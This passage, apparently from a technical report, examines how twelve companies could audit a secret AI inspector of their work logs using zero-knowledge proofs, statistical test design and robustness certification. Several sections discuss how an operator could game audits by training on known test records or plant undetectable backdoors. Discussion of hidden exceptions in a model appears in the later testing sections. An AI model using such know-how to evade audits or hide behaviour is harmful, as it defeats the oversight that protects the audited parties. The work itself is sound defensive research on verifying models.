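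Proving one verdict at a time now takes little enough computation for the running example, though a test on thousands of records multiplies the amount. Record length is a tighter limit than model size. FlashProve's window of 1,024 tokens holds about two pages, so the operator would have to cut a long work log into pieces and have the inspector judge each one separately. If a company had split a large training run into several small ones, each piece of the log might then contain nothing suspicious.

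## What can a proved test show about a secret inspector?

A proof of inference covers one record, but clause B is about a rate. To estimate that rate, the operator can run the inspector on many agreed records, prove every verdict and count the accusations. Sound proofs establish that count. How well it predicts the rate on next month's records depends on who chose the test records, when they chose them and how many they chose.

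### From one verdict to a score

Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) present an early version of such a proof in *zkCNN*. Their system can prove how accurate a secret image classifier is on a public dataset. For a network with 15 million parameters, one prediction took 88.3 seconds to prove, and they scaled the proof up to 20 images. That is too few to measure accuracy well, because a perfect score on 20 images is still compatible with a true error rate of almost 14%, by the calculation used for clause B below.

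In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues turned the idea into a certificate that a developer can publish. Their software converts a model from a standard file format into equations, proves that the model produced the stated output on each test case, and packages the proofs together. Every proof includes a hash of the model's weights, so anyone can check that the test results and any later proof about a user's query come from the same weights.

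The developer can package the proofs in two main ways. The first is to bundle them, which lets anyone compute any score from the outputs, including scores the developer would have preferred not to publish. Each of the twelve companies could then work out the false accusation rate on its own records. The second is to add a further proof that all the individual proofs are valid and that the total is correct, and publish only the total. This takes more computation but hides the individual verdicts, unless the total is zero, in which case every verdict must have been "none".

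Proving time was the main obstacle in 2024. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one output of a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that rate, proving a test on 3,000 records would have taken over three months.

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues reported proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are for 512 tokens, the length of the inspector's records, on one A100, an older data-centre GPU than the H100. Committing to the weights takes roughly another two minutes per billion parameters, but is done only once per update.

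Liang and colleagues estimated these figures by timing each type of operation separately, on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models, and adding up the times, weighted by how often each model uses the operation. For the non-linear steps in their comparison of model sizes, they interpolated between measured values. A complete proof could well take longer. They also had the GPU to themselves during the timing, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other people were using it.

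### The commitment comes first

The last three letters of zkLLMPoT, the system of Liang and colleagues, stand for "proof of training", but the proof covers only a test of the finished model. With the companies as auditors, the protocol would go like this:

1. The companies decide which score the operator must compute and which values are acceptable. The operator translates the architecture and the score into equations.
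2. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The companies choose the test records and send them to the operator.
4. The operator runs the model on the records, states the score and proves it.
5. The companies check the proof and accept the update if the score is in the acceptable range.

For clause B, the score would be the number of "violation" verdicts on lawful records, and the only acceptable value might be zero.

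The order of steps 2 and 3 makes the test informative. An operator that saw the records before committing could train an update that did well on those records and badly on others. The proof would still be valid, because it covers only the records it names. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer who knows the test cases beforehand can produce a model that passes such a test with over 99% accuracy but gets less than 30% of new cases right. Most of the nine published schemes they reviewed either don't specify when the developer sees the test data, or take the developer's model or training data on trust.

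Luck and colleagues recommend the same order, which they call commit-sample-prove, and prove a bound on its errors. Let ℓ be the model's true error rate on the population from which the auditor draws the cases, t the agreed limit and δ a margin. The auditor accepts the model if its error rate on n cases is at most t + δ. The probability that a model with ℓ ≤ t fails is then at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and so is the probability that a model with ℓ > t + 2δ passes. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, this bound is below 0.1%.

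That is good enough for a classifier that may err on several percent of cases, but it is useless for clause B, because twice the margin is 4%, forty times the limit on false accusations. Shrinking the margin enough for the formula to guarantee a rate of 0.1% would take over seven million records, even at 95% confidence. The formula has to work for every possible error rate, so it requires far more records than necessary when errors are rare.

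With twelve companies, someone also has to decide who picks the records. Liang and colleagues assume a single auditor who follows the protocol, and leave multiple auditors to future work. A company friendly with the operator could leak the records early, and a hostile one could submit records designed to make a good update fail.

One solution is for each company to put sealed records into a pool in advance by publishing commitments to them. After the operator commits to the update, each company commits to a random number. The companies then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which records to use. One honest company is enough to make the selection unpredictable. The selection should not come from a hash of the operator's commitment, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, because an operator that had obtained one company's records could keep changing the random number in its commitment until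 the hash selected mostly those records.

The companies may also want to keep their test records from one another. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for this situation, in which a developer proves a model's performance on non-public data from several testers. The system combines zero-knowledge proofs with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data. But it was designed for the same type of image classifier as zkCNN, and the inspector reads text.

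### How many records does clause B need?

Suppose that the inspector falsely accuses on a share p of all lawful records. The chance that it accuses on none of n independently drawn lawful records is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound because an inspector with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. For a bound of 0.1%, n has to be 2,995. At 131 seconds each, the proofs would take about 4.5 days on one GPU of the kind Liang and colleagues used. Ten GPUs could finish in half a day, because the proofs can run in parallel. Checking a proof takes less than half a second, so each company could check the whole test in under 25 minutes.

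Clause B as written, which allows up to ten false accusations in 10,000 records, is weaker than it looks, because an inspector that made exactly ten would pass with an observed rate of 0.1%, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate of false accusations would be 0.17%.

The 5% is also very high by cryptographic standards. Liang and colleagues put the chance of a false proof at about 1 in 2¹²⁷, whereas one in twenty inspectors at the 0.1% limit would pass the test by luck. If the operator submitted such an inspector every month, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed within a year. The companies can keep the yearly chance below 5% by limiting the chance for each update to a twelfth of that, which requires about 5,480 records per test.

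A test that permits no false accusations can fail an honest operator whose inspector is well within the limit. An inspector with a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% limit, would fail on 2,995 records 45% of the time. The companies could instead use 10,000 records and allow four false accusations. That inspector would then pass 95% of the time, while one at the limit would pass only 3% of the time.

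All these tests treat the companies as one group. If each company wanted the 0.1% bound for its own records, the operator would need 2,995 records from every company, or 35,940 in total.

The table shows how long each test would take on one GPU, using the times from Liang and colleagues. The last two rows concern missed violations and clause C.

| What the companies want to know | Records | Errors allowed | 59 s per proof (1.3 billion parameters) | 131 s per proof (13 billion) |
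|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusations below 0.1%, one update | 2,995 | 0 | 2.0 days | 4.5 days |
| The same, easier on a good inspector | 10,000 | 4 | 6.8 days | 15.2 days |
| The same for twelve updates jointly | 5,478 each | 0 | 3.7 days each | 8.3 days each |
| Below 0.1% for each of twelve companies, one update | 35,940 | 0 | 24.5 days | 54.5 days |
| Missed violations below 5%, one update | 59 | 0 | 1 hour | 2.1 hours |
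| Agreement on 400 decided cases | 400 | 0 | 6.6 hours | 14.6 hours |

Most of this is affordable. Even 8.3 days on a GPU rented at $3 an hour costs about $600. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per record, so 5,478 proofs would take about 14 hours.

The records will probably cost more than the proofs. The operator learns the records when it takes the test, so the companies can use each one only once. Luck and colleagues think secure audits are unlikely if the auditor reuses test data that the developer has largely seen. Twelve tests a year would therefore take about 66,000 fresh lawful records, and somebody has to confirm that each one is lawful. If a reviewer spent five minutes on a record, each monthly test would take about 460 hours of reading, which is full-time work for three people.

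### Withdrawing a failed update

The 5% applies to a single attempt. If the operator may withdraw an update that fails, retrain it slightly and submit it again with fresh test records, an inspector at the 0.1% limit has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Even an honest operator that keeps retraining until an update passes benefits from luck, and may believe that the last round of training fixed the problem.

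The companies can at least count the attempts, since each one starts with a published commitment. They could allow one retry a month. Or they could make the test stricter each time, so that a bad update has at most a 2.5% chance of passing on the first attempt and 1.25% on the second, with the limit halving again with each further attempt. The operator then has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a bad update through, however many times it tries. The first attempt needs 3,688 records, and each further attempt needs about 693 more than the one before.

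A missing proof has to count as a failure. The operator can run the inspector on the test records as soon as it receives them, so it can learn the result before anyone else. If it could then withdraw the update by claiming a technical problem, the companies would never see a failed test.

They also need to agree on what happens after a failure. Keeping last month's version in use is the obvious fallback, but it gives the companies more time to learn how to get around it. An operator under pressure to replace an ageing inspector has more reason to ask for another attempt, which the companies may have less reason to grant.

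### Missed violations and decided cases

An inspector that always answered "none" would pass any test on lawful records. Adding violations to the sample in their natural proportion wouldn't help much. If one record in 1,000 showed a violation, 2,995 records would contain about three, and this inspector would still be right 99.9% of the time.

So testing whether the inspector catches at least 95% of violations requires a separate sample. By the same calculation, 59 violations are enough if the inspector catches all of them, and 93 are enough if it misses one. The proofs take a few hours at most.

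Finding the violations is harder. The companies would need 59 new ones every month, and they only know about violations that somebody caught. They could also stage some, but only the kinds that the people staging them could think of. An inspector will probably do better on both kinds than on violations that a company has worked to hide, so the 5% limit may be much too optimistic for the cases that matter most.

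Clause C can be checked without statistics if it covers only listed cases. The operator proves the new version's verdict on each of 400 decided cases, and the clause either holds or fails. The operator may know the list in advance and train the update on it, because the clause is meant to make the new version repeat those verdicts. But since the update may have been trained on the list, agreement on those cases is weak evidence of how it will judge similar cases that are not listed.

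To learn about those as well, the companies could draw fresh records after the commitment and compare the March and April versions' verdicts on them. If the versions agreed on all of 299 records, that would show, at 95% confidence, that they differ on less than 1% of such records. The operator would have to prove two verdicts per record, one from each version.

### Test records and real ones

South and colleagues concede that their certificates are only as useful as the evaluation behind them. For the inspector, the calculation for clause B depends heavily on the records being drawn independently. Suppose the 2,995 records came from only thirty projects, about a hundred pages each. If the inspector misunderstood one project's jargon, it might make accusations on most of its pages, so pages from the same project would tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, the test would amount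 to thirty independent draws, and a perfect score would only show that the rate was below about 10%.

The records also come from the past. Companies switch to new software, start new kinds of projects and change how they write their logs, partly in response to earlier verdicts. A company may also refuse to show its rivals real work logs. It could remove the sensitive parts, but the test records would then look different from the ones the inspector normally reads.

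At the end of each month, the companies could also draw a random sample of the records that the inspector had judged and ask reviewers for the right verdicts. This would need no new proofs if the operator had already proved every verdict. The check would come too late to help anyone falsely accused that month, but it would measure the error rate on real conduct. It also fits the advice of Luck and colleagues, who consider continuous sampling of fresh data important for a successful audit system.

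Wrong labels can make even a perfect inspector fail clause B, and this is more likely when the test allows no errors. If reviewers missed a violation in one in 1,000 of the records they labeled lawful, a perfect inspector would fail a test with 2,995 records 95% of the time. For it to pass 95% of the time, reviewers could make no more than one such mistake in about 58,000 records, which is hardly realistic for rules that contain words like "reasonable".

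It would be fairer to mix the disputed records with others and give them all to new reviewers, who don't know which ones the inspector flagged, than to recheck only the flagged records. Rechecking only those would let the operator contest every failure, and nobody would re-examine the records where the inspector's verdict matched the label.

### Behaviour that a test is unlikely to find

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If the inspector gave a strange verdict on one record in a million, a sample of 2,995 records would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. This matters most for clauses D and G, because an operator that wanted to use the inspector against one company would not need to do so often.

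The companies can improve their chances by choosing some test records deliberately. Commit-then-challenge allows this because the operator cannot adapt the update to a record it hasn't seen. A company worried about its unreleased product, for example, could submit lawful records that mention a similar product. South and colleagues found the idea that users might challenge a model with their own test set in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, which extended inference proofs to larger image classifiers. The calculation for clause B has to exclude these hand-picked records, though, because they are not a random sample.

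Deliberate testing also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can in some cases give a model hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will find. A perfect test score therefore cannot rule out that the operator has built in an exception for somebody.

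A later result is somewhat more encouraging. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that when hidden behaviour enters a model only through the labels of its training data, someone who has the weights and enough labelled examples of the behaviour can work out what triggers it. The twelve companies have neither the weights nor the examples, so they can't use this method.

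Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found that hidden behaviour can sometimes be removed without being detected. Their example is a program that adds numbers but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Because each question contains a random number, whoever planted the errors cannot make a particular sum come out wrong. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

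This method would in principle suit a secret inspector, because it needs no access to the weights. But it works for addition because anyone can rewrite one sum as several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear functions or polynomials. Deciding whether a page of work logs shows a violation is not known to be such a task, and nobody knows how to replace a question about one page with questions about random pages whose answers would settle it.

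## What can be proved for every input, not only the tested ones?

Clause E requires the same verdict on every harmless variant of a record, and a single page can have billions of variants. A verification program can sometimes determine whether this requirement holds without testing each one. It uses the network's weights to work out how low the score could fall anywhere in a whole region of inputs. If even the lowest possible score is above the threshold for "violation", every input in the region gets that verdict.

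The program needs the weights, so only the operator can run it. The operator then has to prove to the companies that the program's answer is right.

### An inspector with two inputs

Suppose the inspector receives only two numbers about a record, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score

s = relu(2x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ − 3x₂)

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. It answers "violation" if s exceeds 0.5. For the record (0.6, 0.2), the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The question is whether the verdict could change if each input moved by up to 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.

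The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of each quantity separately:

2x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.7 and 1.3
x₁ − 3x₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4
s ≥ 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3

Since 0.3 is below 0.5, the method cannot certify the verdict. It is too pessimistic because it combines the first term's smallest value, at (0.5, 0.3), with the second term's largest value, at (0.7, 0.1), and the two cannot occur together.

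CROWN, an algorithm from 2018 that many current verification tools build on, avoids much of this by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. It replaces each relu with straight lines that lie above and below it. The first relu needs no replacement here, because its input is always positive. For the second, CROWN uses the line through the relu's values at the two ends of its range:

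relu(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.2 for z between −0.4 and 0.4

Substituting this line gives

s ≥ (2x₁ − x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − 3x₂) − 0.2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.2

The right side is smallest at (0.5, 0.1), where it equals 0.6. This is above 0.5, so the verdict is "violation" throughout the region.

In a deeper network, CROWN goes through the layers in order. For each layer, it works backwards to the inputs, replacing every relu on the way with one of its two lines. To compute a lower bound, it uses the lower line for a relu with a positive coefficient and the upper line for one with a negative coefficient.

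The true minimum of s in the region is 0.7, so CROWN's bound is still slightly too low. If the threshold were 0.65, the verdict would be just as stable, but CROWN could not certify it.

### Why not compute the exact minimum?

This is easy in the toy example. If x₁ − 3x₂ is negative, the second relu is 0 and s = 2x₁ − x₂. Otherwise s = x₁ + 2x₂. The minimum of s is 0.7 in both cases.

A relu whose input could have either sign gives two cases, and n such relus can give up to 2ⁿ. A network with 20 of them may have about a million cases, and one with 300 may have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some programs rule out many cases early, but probably no program can do this for every network. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* that exact verification of relu networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on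 every network would therefore also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as many kinds of scheduling, that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Methods that scale to larger networks therefore do not always find the answer. They return either "certified" or "unknown", and "unknown" may mean that the verdict can change or only that the bound was too loose to prove that it can't.

Song and colleagues' experiments with CROWN's bounds show how often this happens. Their first tests used networks that recognise handwritten digits and let every pixel change by up to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method certified 49 of 100 images with three layers of 256 neurons, and 30 of 99 with seven layers. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, it certified none on either network. On a ten-layer network for small colour photographs, it certified 28 of 52 images for changes of up to only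 0.001. A digital photograph normally has 256 levels per colour, which are about 0.004 apart, so changes this small could not produce any other photograph that such a file could store.

Sampling the region avoids the difficulty of exact verification and takes less computation. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) describes a system that uses verifiable randomness to choose inputs and proves the network's behaviour on them. However, the samples can miss small parts of the region where the verdict changes. If the toy inspector's threshold were 0.72, the verdict would change in two corners that make up 0.5% of the region, and 100 random samples would miss both corners 61% of the time. For an inspector that takes thousands of inputs instead of two, such corners can make up a far smaller share of the region.

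### Proving the bound without showing the weights

Yadav and colleagues observed that certifying fairness, in the sense that similar cases get the same decision, can be reduced to certifying robustness. For their system, FairProof, they designed an algorithm whose steps are relatively easy to prove in zero knowledge. But FairProof goes through the possible on-off combinations of ReLUs, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. According to Zhong and colleagues, it handles only about 100 parameters.

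Zhong and colleagues' own system, PANDA, uses CROWN instead. The operator first runs CROWN outside the proof, and then proves only that the resulting bounds are valid. This helps because choosing a good line can take a long search, while checking a line takes a few equations. For the toy inspector, the operator would commit to the weights and CROWN's intermediate results, then prove that:

1. The ranges 0.7 to 1.3 and −0.4 to 0.4 follow from the committed weights.
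2. The line 0.5z + 0.2 meets the relu at both ends of the range.
3. Substituting the line gives 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.2, which is never below 0.6 in the region.
4. This bound is above the threshold.

The companies know the record, the permitted change of 0.1, the threshold of 0.5 and the architecture. They don't learn the weights, the line or the bound of 0.6.

The second step needs only two points because a relu bends upwards, so a straight line joining two points on it never falls below it between them. If the operator cheated by using 0.5z without the 0.2, the bound would come out at 0.8, which is higher than the true minimum. But the check would fail at z = −0.4, where this line gives −0.2 and the relu gives 0.

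### The four-point check

Some networks use S-shaped functions, such as tanh, instead of relus. Tanh rises from −1 to 1, bending upwards on the left and downwards on the right. A line that is above the curve at both ends of a range can therefore fall below it in the middle, and the range contains infinitely many points to check.

Zhong and colleagues reduce the points that must be checked to four. The gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where they have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has at most two points with any given slope, one on each side of zero, so checking those two and the two ends is enough.

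The difficulty is that a point of equal slope may lie outside the range, where it doesn't matter if the line is below the curve. If the operator had to say which points were outside, it would reveal something about the range, which depends on the secret weights. So for the right-hand point z₂, the operator proves a single inequality that covers both cases:

(u − z₂) · (line at z₂ − curve at z₂) ≥ 0

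Here u is the upper end of the range. If z₂ is inside the range, the first factor is positive and the line must be on or above the curve. If z₂ is outside, the first factor is negative and the line must be on or below the curve.

For tanh between −1.5 and 0.2, the line through the two ends has a slope of about 0.65, and the curve has the same slope at z₂ = 0.68. There the line is at 0.51 and the curve is at 0.59, so both factors are negative and their product is positive. The check therefore passes, which is correct because 0.68 lies outside the range.

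The inequality is stricter than necessary, since a line above the curve everywhere would fail it if z₂ were outside the range. But Zhong and colleagues prove that the lines CROWN chooses always satisfy it. For an upper line, the left-hand point has to satisfy the ordinary condition wherever that point is.

### PANDA's results

Zhong and colleagues ran each proof on a single processor core with up to 72 gibibytes of memory. The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters. For each network, the table shows how many of at most 100 cases CROWN certified and what it took to prove one of them.

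| Task | Layers × neurons per hidden layer | Function | Cases certified | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 × 1,024 | relu | 100 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Handwritten digits | 4 × 1,024 | tanh | 99 | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |
| Is a medical query high-risk? | 2 × 128 | relu | 54 | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Did a person or a bot write this? | 2 × 128 | relu | 3 | 20 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
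| Safe actions for a lunar lander | 3 × 64 | relu | 18 | 37 s | 1.5 s | 5 MB |

They also compared PANDA with FairProof, after rewriting a part of FairProof that its developers had never released. On FairProof's own example, a network with ten hidden neurons, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66. FairProof's proof was 19 kilobytes, compared with 4 megabytes for PANDA's, and took 0.02 seconds to check. But on the smallest digit network, which has 20 hidden neurons, FairProof's preparation alone took 32 minutes. Four of the five proofs that followed ran for over an hour without finishing, and the fifth needed more than 512 gibibytes of memory.

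The results for text matter most for the inspector, and they are much worse than those for digits. CROWN certified barely half of the medical queries and almost none of the texts in the bot-detection task, although both networks are tiny. The operator cannot produce a proof for the rest, even where the network's verdict is stable. A good inspector might therefore fail a clause that required a certificate for every record. Requiring certificates for an agreed share of records would be more realistic, but that share would have to depend on what CROWN can certify for networks of that type.

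Each certificate also covers only one record and the inputs near it. Each takes 226 seconds, so certifying 10,000 records would take 26 days on one core or about six hours on 100 cores.

Faster verification programs would hardly reduce this, because CROWN took only 0.44 of the 226 seconds on the large relu network. Scepter, a tool from *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), was 46 times as fast as another tool on one network, but even that speedup would save less than half a second here. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) studies reusing intermediate results from one input to the next, and found that how often this works varies widely. To save much time, the operator would have to reuse parts of the zero-knowledge proof itself.

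### Rounding can make a bound false

CROWN's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, while PANDA works with rounded integers. Zhong and colleagues say a valid PANDA proof shows that the rounded equations hold, but they haven't established that this makes even the quantised network robust. If rounding pushed a bound up from 0.49 to 0.51, the proof could pass even though the exact bound was below the threshold.

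In tests, PANDA certified every case that CROWN did. With 14-bit numbers, its bounds differed from CROWN's by 6.3% on average for the worst network and by much less for most others. In the one test with 8-bit numbers, the difference was 12.6%. The companies could demand a safety margin, such as a bound of 0.55 instead of 0.5, but that margin would rest on a judgement about typical errors, not on a proof.

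Azkaban, a system by Das, Ng and colleagues (2026), offers a proof. According to Zhong and colleagues, it uses interval analysis to ensure that the guarantee still holds after rounding. Interval analysis generally keeps a lower and an upper limit for every rounded number, and rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so that the exact value always lies between them. This makes the bounds slightly looser. Zhong and colleagues say that PANDA generates proofs faster than Azkaban and that its proofs are much smaller, though Azkaban is a rival to their system. They suggest adding Azkaban's analysis to PANDA in future work.

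Azkaban also replaces CROWN with an algorithm based on zonotopes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists these among the shapes that can enclose all the values a network might compute, along with boxes, which correspond to interval arithmetic, and more general polyhedra. A zonotope describes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For the toy inspector, x₁ = 0.6 + 0.1e₁ and x₂ = 0.2 + 0.1e₂. The second relu lies in a band of height 0.2, which adds a third unknown, and the score becomes

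s = 0.9 + 0.15e₁ + 0.05e₂ − 0.1e₃

Its lowest value is 0.9 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.6, the same as CROWN's bound.

The version of PANDA that Zhong and colleagues timed leaves out the zero-knowledge layer, and they warn against using that version to protect a confidential model. They estimate that adding the layer would increase proving time by only a small constant factor. PANDA also makes the model's architecture public, although they suggest that an operator could disguise the exact dimensions with dummy layers. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes another architecture-hiding protocol, which scales to networks with up to a billion parameters.

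### When the record is confidential too

PANDA's proof concerns a record that both sides know. But a company may want to check whether the inspector is stable around one of its real work logs without showing the log to anyone. Song and colleagues' system, SecureCROWN, allows this by having the company and the operator compute CROWN's bound together through multi-party computation. Only the company learns the result.

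CROWN normally treats a relu differently depending on whether its input is always positive, always negative or undecided. As in PANDA, these cases need careful treatment because they depend on secrets. SecureCROWN replaces them with one formula for the slope of the line above the relu:

slope = relu(upper end) / (relu(upper end) + relu(−lower end))

For the toy inspector, this gives 1.3/(1.3 + 0) = 1 for the first relu and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5 for the second, both as before. The actual formula adds 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid division by zero. This makes the slope slightly too small, so the line can fall just below the relu. In the experiments, SecureCROWN's conclusions still matched those of ordinary CROWN in every case.

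The online computation took 0.1 to 200 seconds and required up to 604 megabytes of communication. The largest network, which has ten layers of 200 neurons, also needed 31 gigabytes of random data prepared in advance.

SecureCROWN would suit a company that trusts the operator to follow the protocol. Its security proof assumes that both sides follow it and that a third party who colludes with neither supplies the random data. A dishonest operator could enter the weights of a more stable model. The company also couldn't use the result to convince the other eleven, whereas anyone can check a PANDA proof. PANDA's approach is therefore better for an inspector whose operator may be under suspicion. The operator could keep the record private by committing to it, if the proof system supports this.

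### Limits on the influence of a company's name

A certificate around one record does little to establish clause D, which is supposed to hold for all records. The operator could instead derive a limit directly from the weights. Suppose the toy inspector had a third input n, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the company's name, and its first term were relu(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.02n). Changing n could then change the score by at most 0.02 on any record, so the name could affect the verdict only on records that score within 0.02 of the threshold. To prove this, the operator would only need to show that the secret weight on n is at most 0.02.

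Such limits get weaker in deep networks because each layer may amplify the change. If each of twelve layers could double it, a change of 0.02 could grow to about 82, a limit too large to rule anything out. The actual effect might be tiny, but multiplying the layers' worst cases cannot show that.

Zhang and colleagues' system, FAIRZK, combines a network's weights with group averages to prove a fairness bound. It took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters, which is about as long as PANDA took for its largest network, with one-sixteenth as many parameters. Zhong and colleagues consider bounds of this kind weaker than their own, a drawback that comes from covering many inputs at once.

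FAIRZK might work well for an inspector that judges companies on numerical data. The groups would be two companies' records, and the operator would prove a limit on how differently the inspector treats them on average. The inspector could still treat particular records unequally. The method also needs meaningful averages, which pages of text lack.

### Comparing the March and April versions on all records

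A similar calculation could extend clause C beyond the list of decided cases. Suppose the toy inspector is the March version, and retraining produces the April version by changing only the first weight, from 2 to 2.1. Subtracting the two versions' score ranges gives a bound too wide to be useful, because it treats the versions as unrelated. In the region around (0.6, 0.2), interval arithmetic puts March's score between 0.3 and 1.3 and April's between 0.35 and 1.37, so April's score minus March's would lie between −0.95 and 1.07.

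It is much better to follow the difference directly. The second terms are identical and cancel, and the first terms differ by 0.1x₁, so April's score is 0.05 to 0.07 higher. For all inputs between 0 and 1, it is at most 0.1 higher and never lower. The two versions can therefore disagree only on records whose March score was between 0.4 and 0.5. This holds for every possible record, which no test could establish.

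The operator could try to prove this with PANDA by treating both versions as one large network whose output is the difference of their scores. CROWN would then replace the second relu twice, once for each version, without using the fact that the two cancel out. With a lower line of the same slope as the upper one, it would bound the difference between −0.15 and 0.27 across the region. That range is far better than −0.95 to 1.07 but much looser than the exact one. Tools designed for comparisons can do better. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies zonotopes to the related problem of comparing two inputs to the same network.

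Real retraining usually changes every weight, so few terms cancel. The method would work best if the operator made only small adjustments each month, perhaps to a few layers. This conflicts with the reason for retraining, because an April version that is provably almost the same as March's would give the companies little new to learn.

### How far is this from a language model?

PANDA's largest network is small compared with any useful language model. GPT-2's smallest version has 43 times as many parameters, but the main difficulty is width. For each layer of GPT-2, a record of 512 tokens produces 393,216 numbers, which is 384 times the width of PANDA's largest network. CROWN's running time grows with the cube of the width, so this difference alone would multiply it by about 57 million. A careful program could avoid much of this work because a language model applies the same weights to every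 token, but the gap would probably remain enormous.

Language models are also built differently. Almost all of them are transformers, whose attention steps multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If two numbers can each be anything from 0 to 1 and both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, but the tightest bounds of CROWN's type only show that it is between 0 and 0.5. The bounds get looser with each layer. PANDA can check only relus and S-shaped functions of a single number, so its developers would have to add checks for attention and for GeLU, which is not S-shaped. SecureCROWN currently supports only fully connected relu networks. Ordinary verification programs, which can read the weights, have handled small transformers, but not ones close in size to current language models.

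One way to handle larger networks is to verify a simplified version. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into a proof about a smaller, abstract network and a proof that this network's guarantees carry over to the original. In principle, the operator could put both proofs inside a zero-knowledge proof. Elboher and colleagues call their work preliminary, and the second proof would still have to deal with the full-sized network.

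The networks in PANDA's text experiments take a fixed list of numbers as input, so an earlier step has to turn the text into numbers, and the certificate doesn't cover that step. Even a perfect verification program could only certify a defined region of inputs, and there is no agreed measure of what counts as a small change to a page of text.

The companies could avoid some of this by splitting the inspector in two. A public language model would extract agreed facts from the record, such as the size of a training run and the date of a report, and a small secret network would reach the verdict from those numbers. PANDA could then certify the secret part, and "small change" would have a clear meaning, such as 1% of the reported size. But the companies could study the public part's weights and learn to write logs that make it extract the wrong facts. How much secrecy they would lose depends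 on whether gaming the extraction is easier than gaming the verdict.

For the edits that clause E is mainly about, the operator may not need to verify the network. A public first step could rewrite all dates in one format, standardise the spacing and convert British spellings to American ones. Two versions of a record that differ only in these ways would then reach the network as identical text and get the same verdict, whatever the weights. This would work for every combination of such edits and for a model of any size. The parties would have to settle ambiguous cases, such as whether 03/04 is in March or April. No simple program can reduce every paraphrase to a standard form, so the companies would still have to rely on tests for reworded sentences.

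## What can be proved about how the update was trained?

Tests can miss behaviour that the operator deliberately hid in the inspector. Clause F reduces this risk by covering the training itself, because an operator that followed an agreed method on agreed data had far fewer chances to hide anything. To prove the clause, the operator commits to the training data, the starting weights and the random seed, which is the number the training program uses to derive every random choice, such as the order of the records. The operator then proves that running the agreed program on these inputs produces the weights behind April's commitment.

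### One training step

Training consists of many small corrections. Suppose a model has a single weight w = 3 and predicts w·x, and a training example has x = 2 and the right answer y = 10. One step has three phases:

- Forward pass: the prediction is 3·2 = 6, so the error is 6 − 10 = −4.
- Backward pass: the program computes the gradient, which measures how the loss (here half the squared error) changes with the weight. It is −4·2 = −8.
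- Weight change: the program subtracts the gradient times a learning rate of 0.1, so the new weight is 3 + 0.8 = 3.8.

The new prediction is 7.6, which is closer to 10. The operator commits to 3.8 and proves all three calculations. In a real network, the backward pass is mostly matrix products, which sumcheck can verify. Lookup tables can handle the gradients of softmax and similar functions.

Rounding needs more care in training than in inference. With a scale of 10, any correction smaller than 0.05 would round to zero and leave the weight unchanged, so training needs a finer scale. The operator also has to train in the same integer arithmetic that the proof uses, because ordinary floating-point training would produce slightly different weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) describes this restriction as common to all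 the earlier systems it reviews.

### Ten thousand steps

Each step has to start from the weights that the previous step produced, so the commitment to 3.8 appears in two proofs, as the result of one step and the starting point of the next. This links the steps, but the companies still have to check one proof per step.

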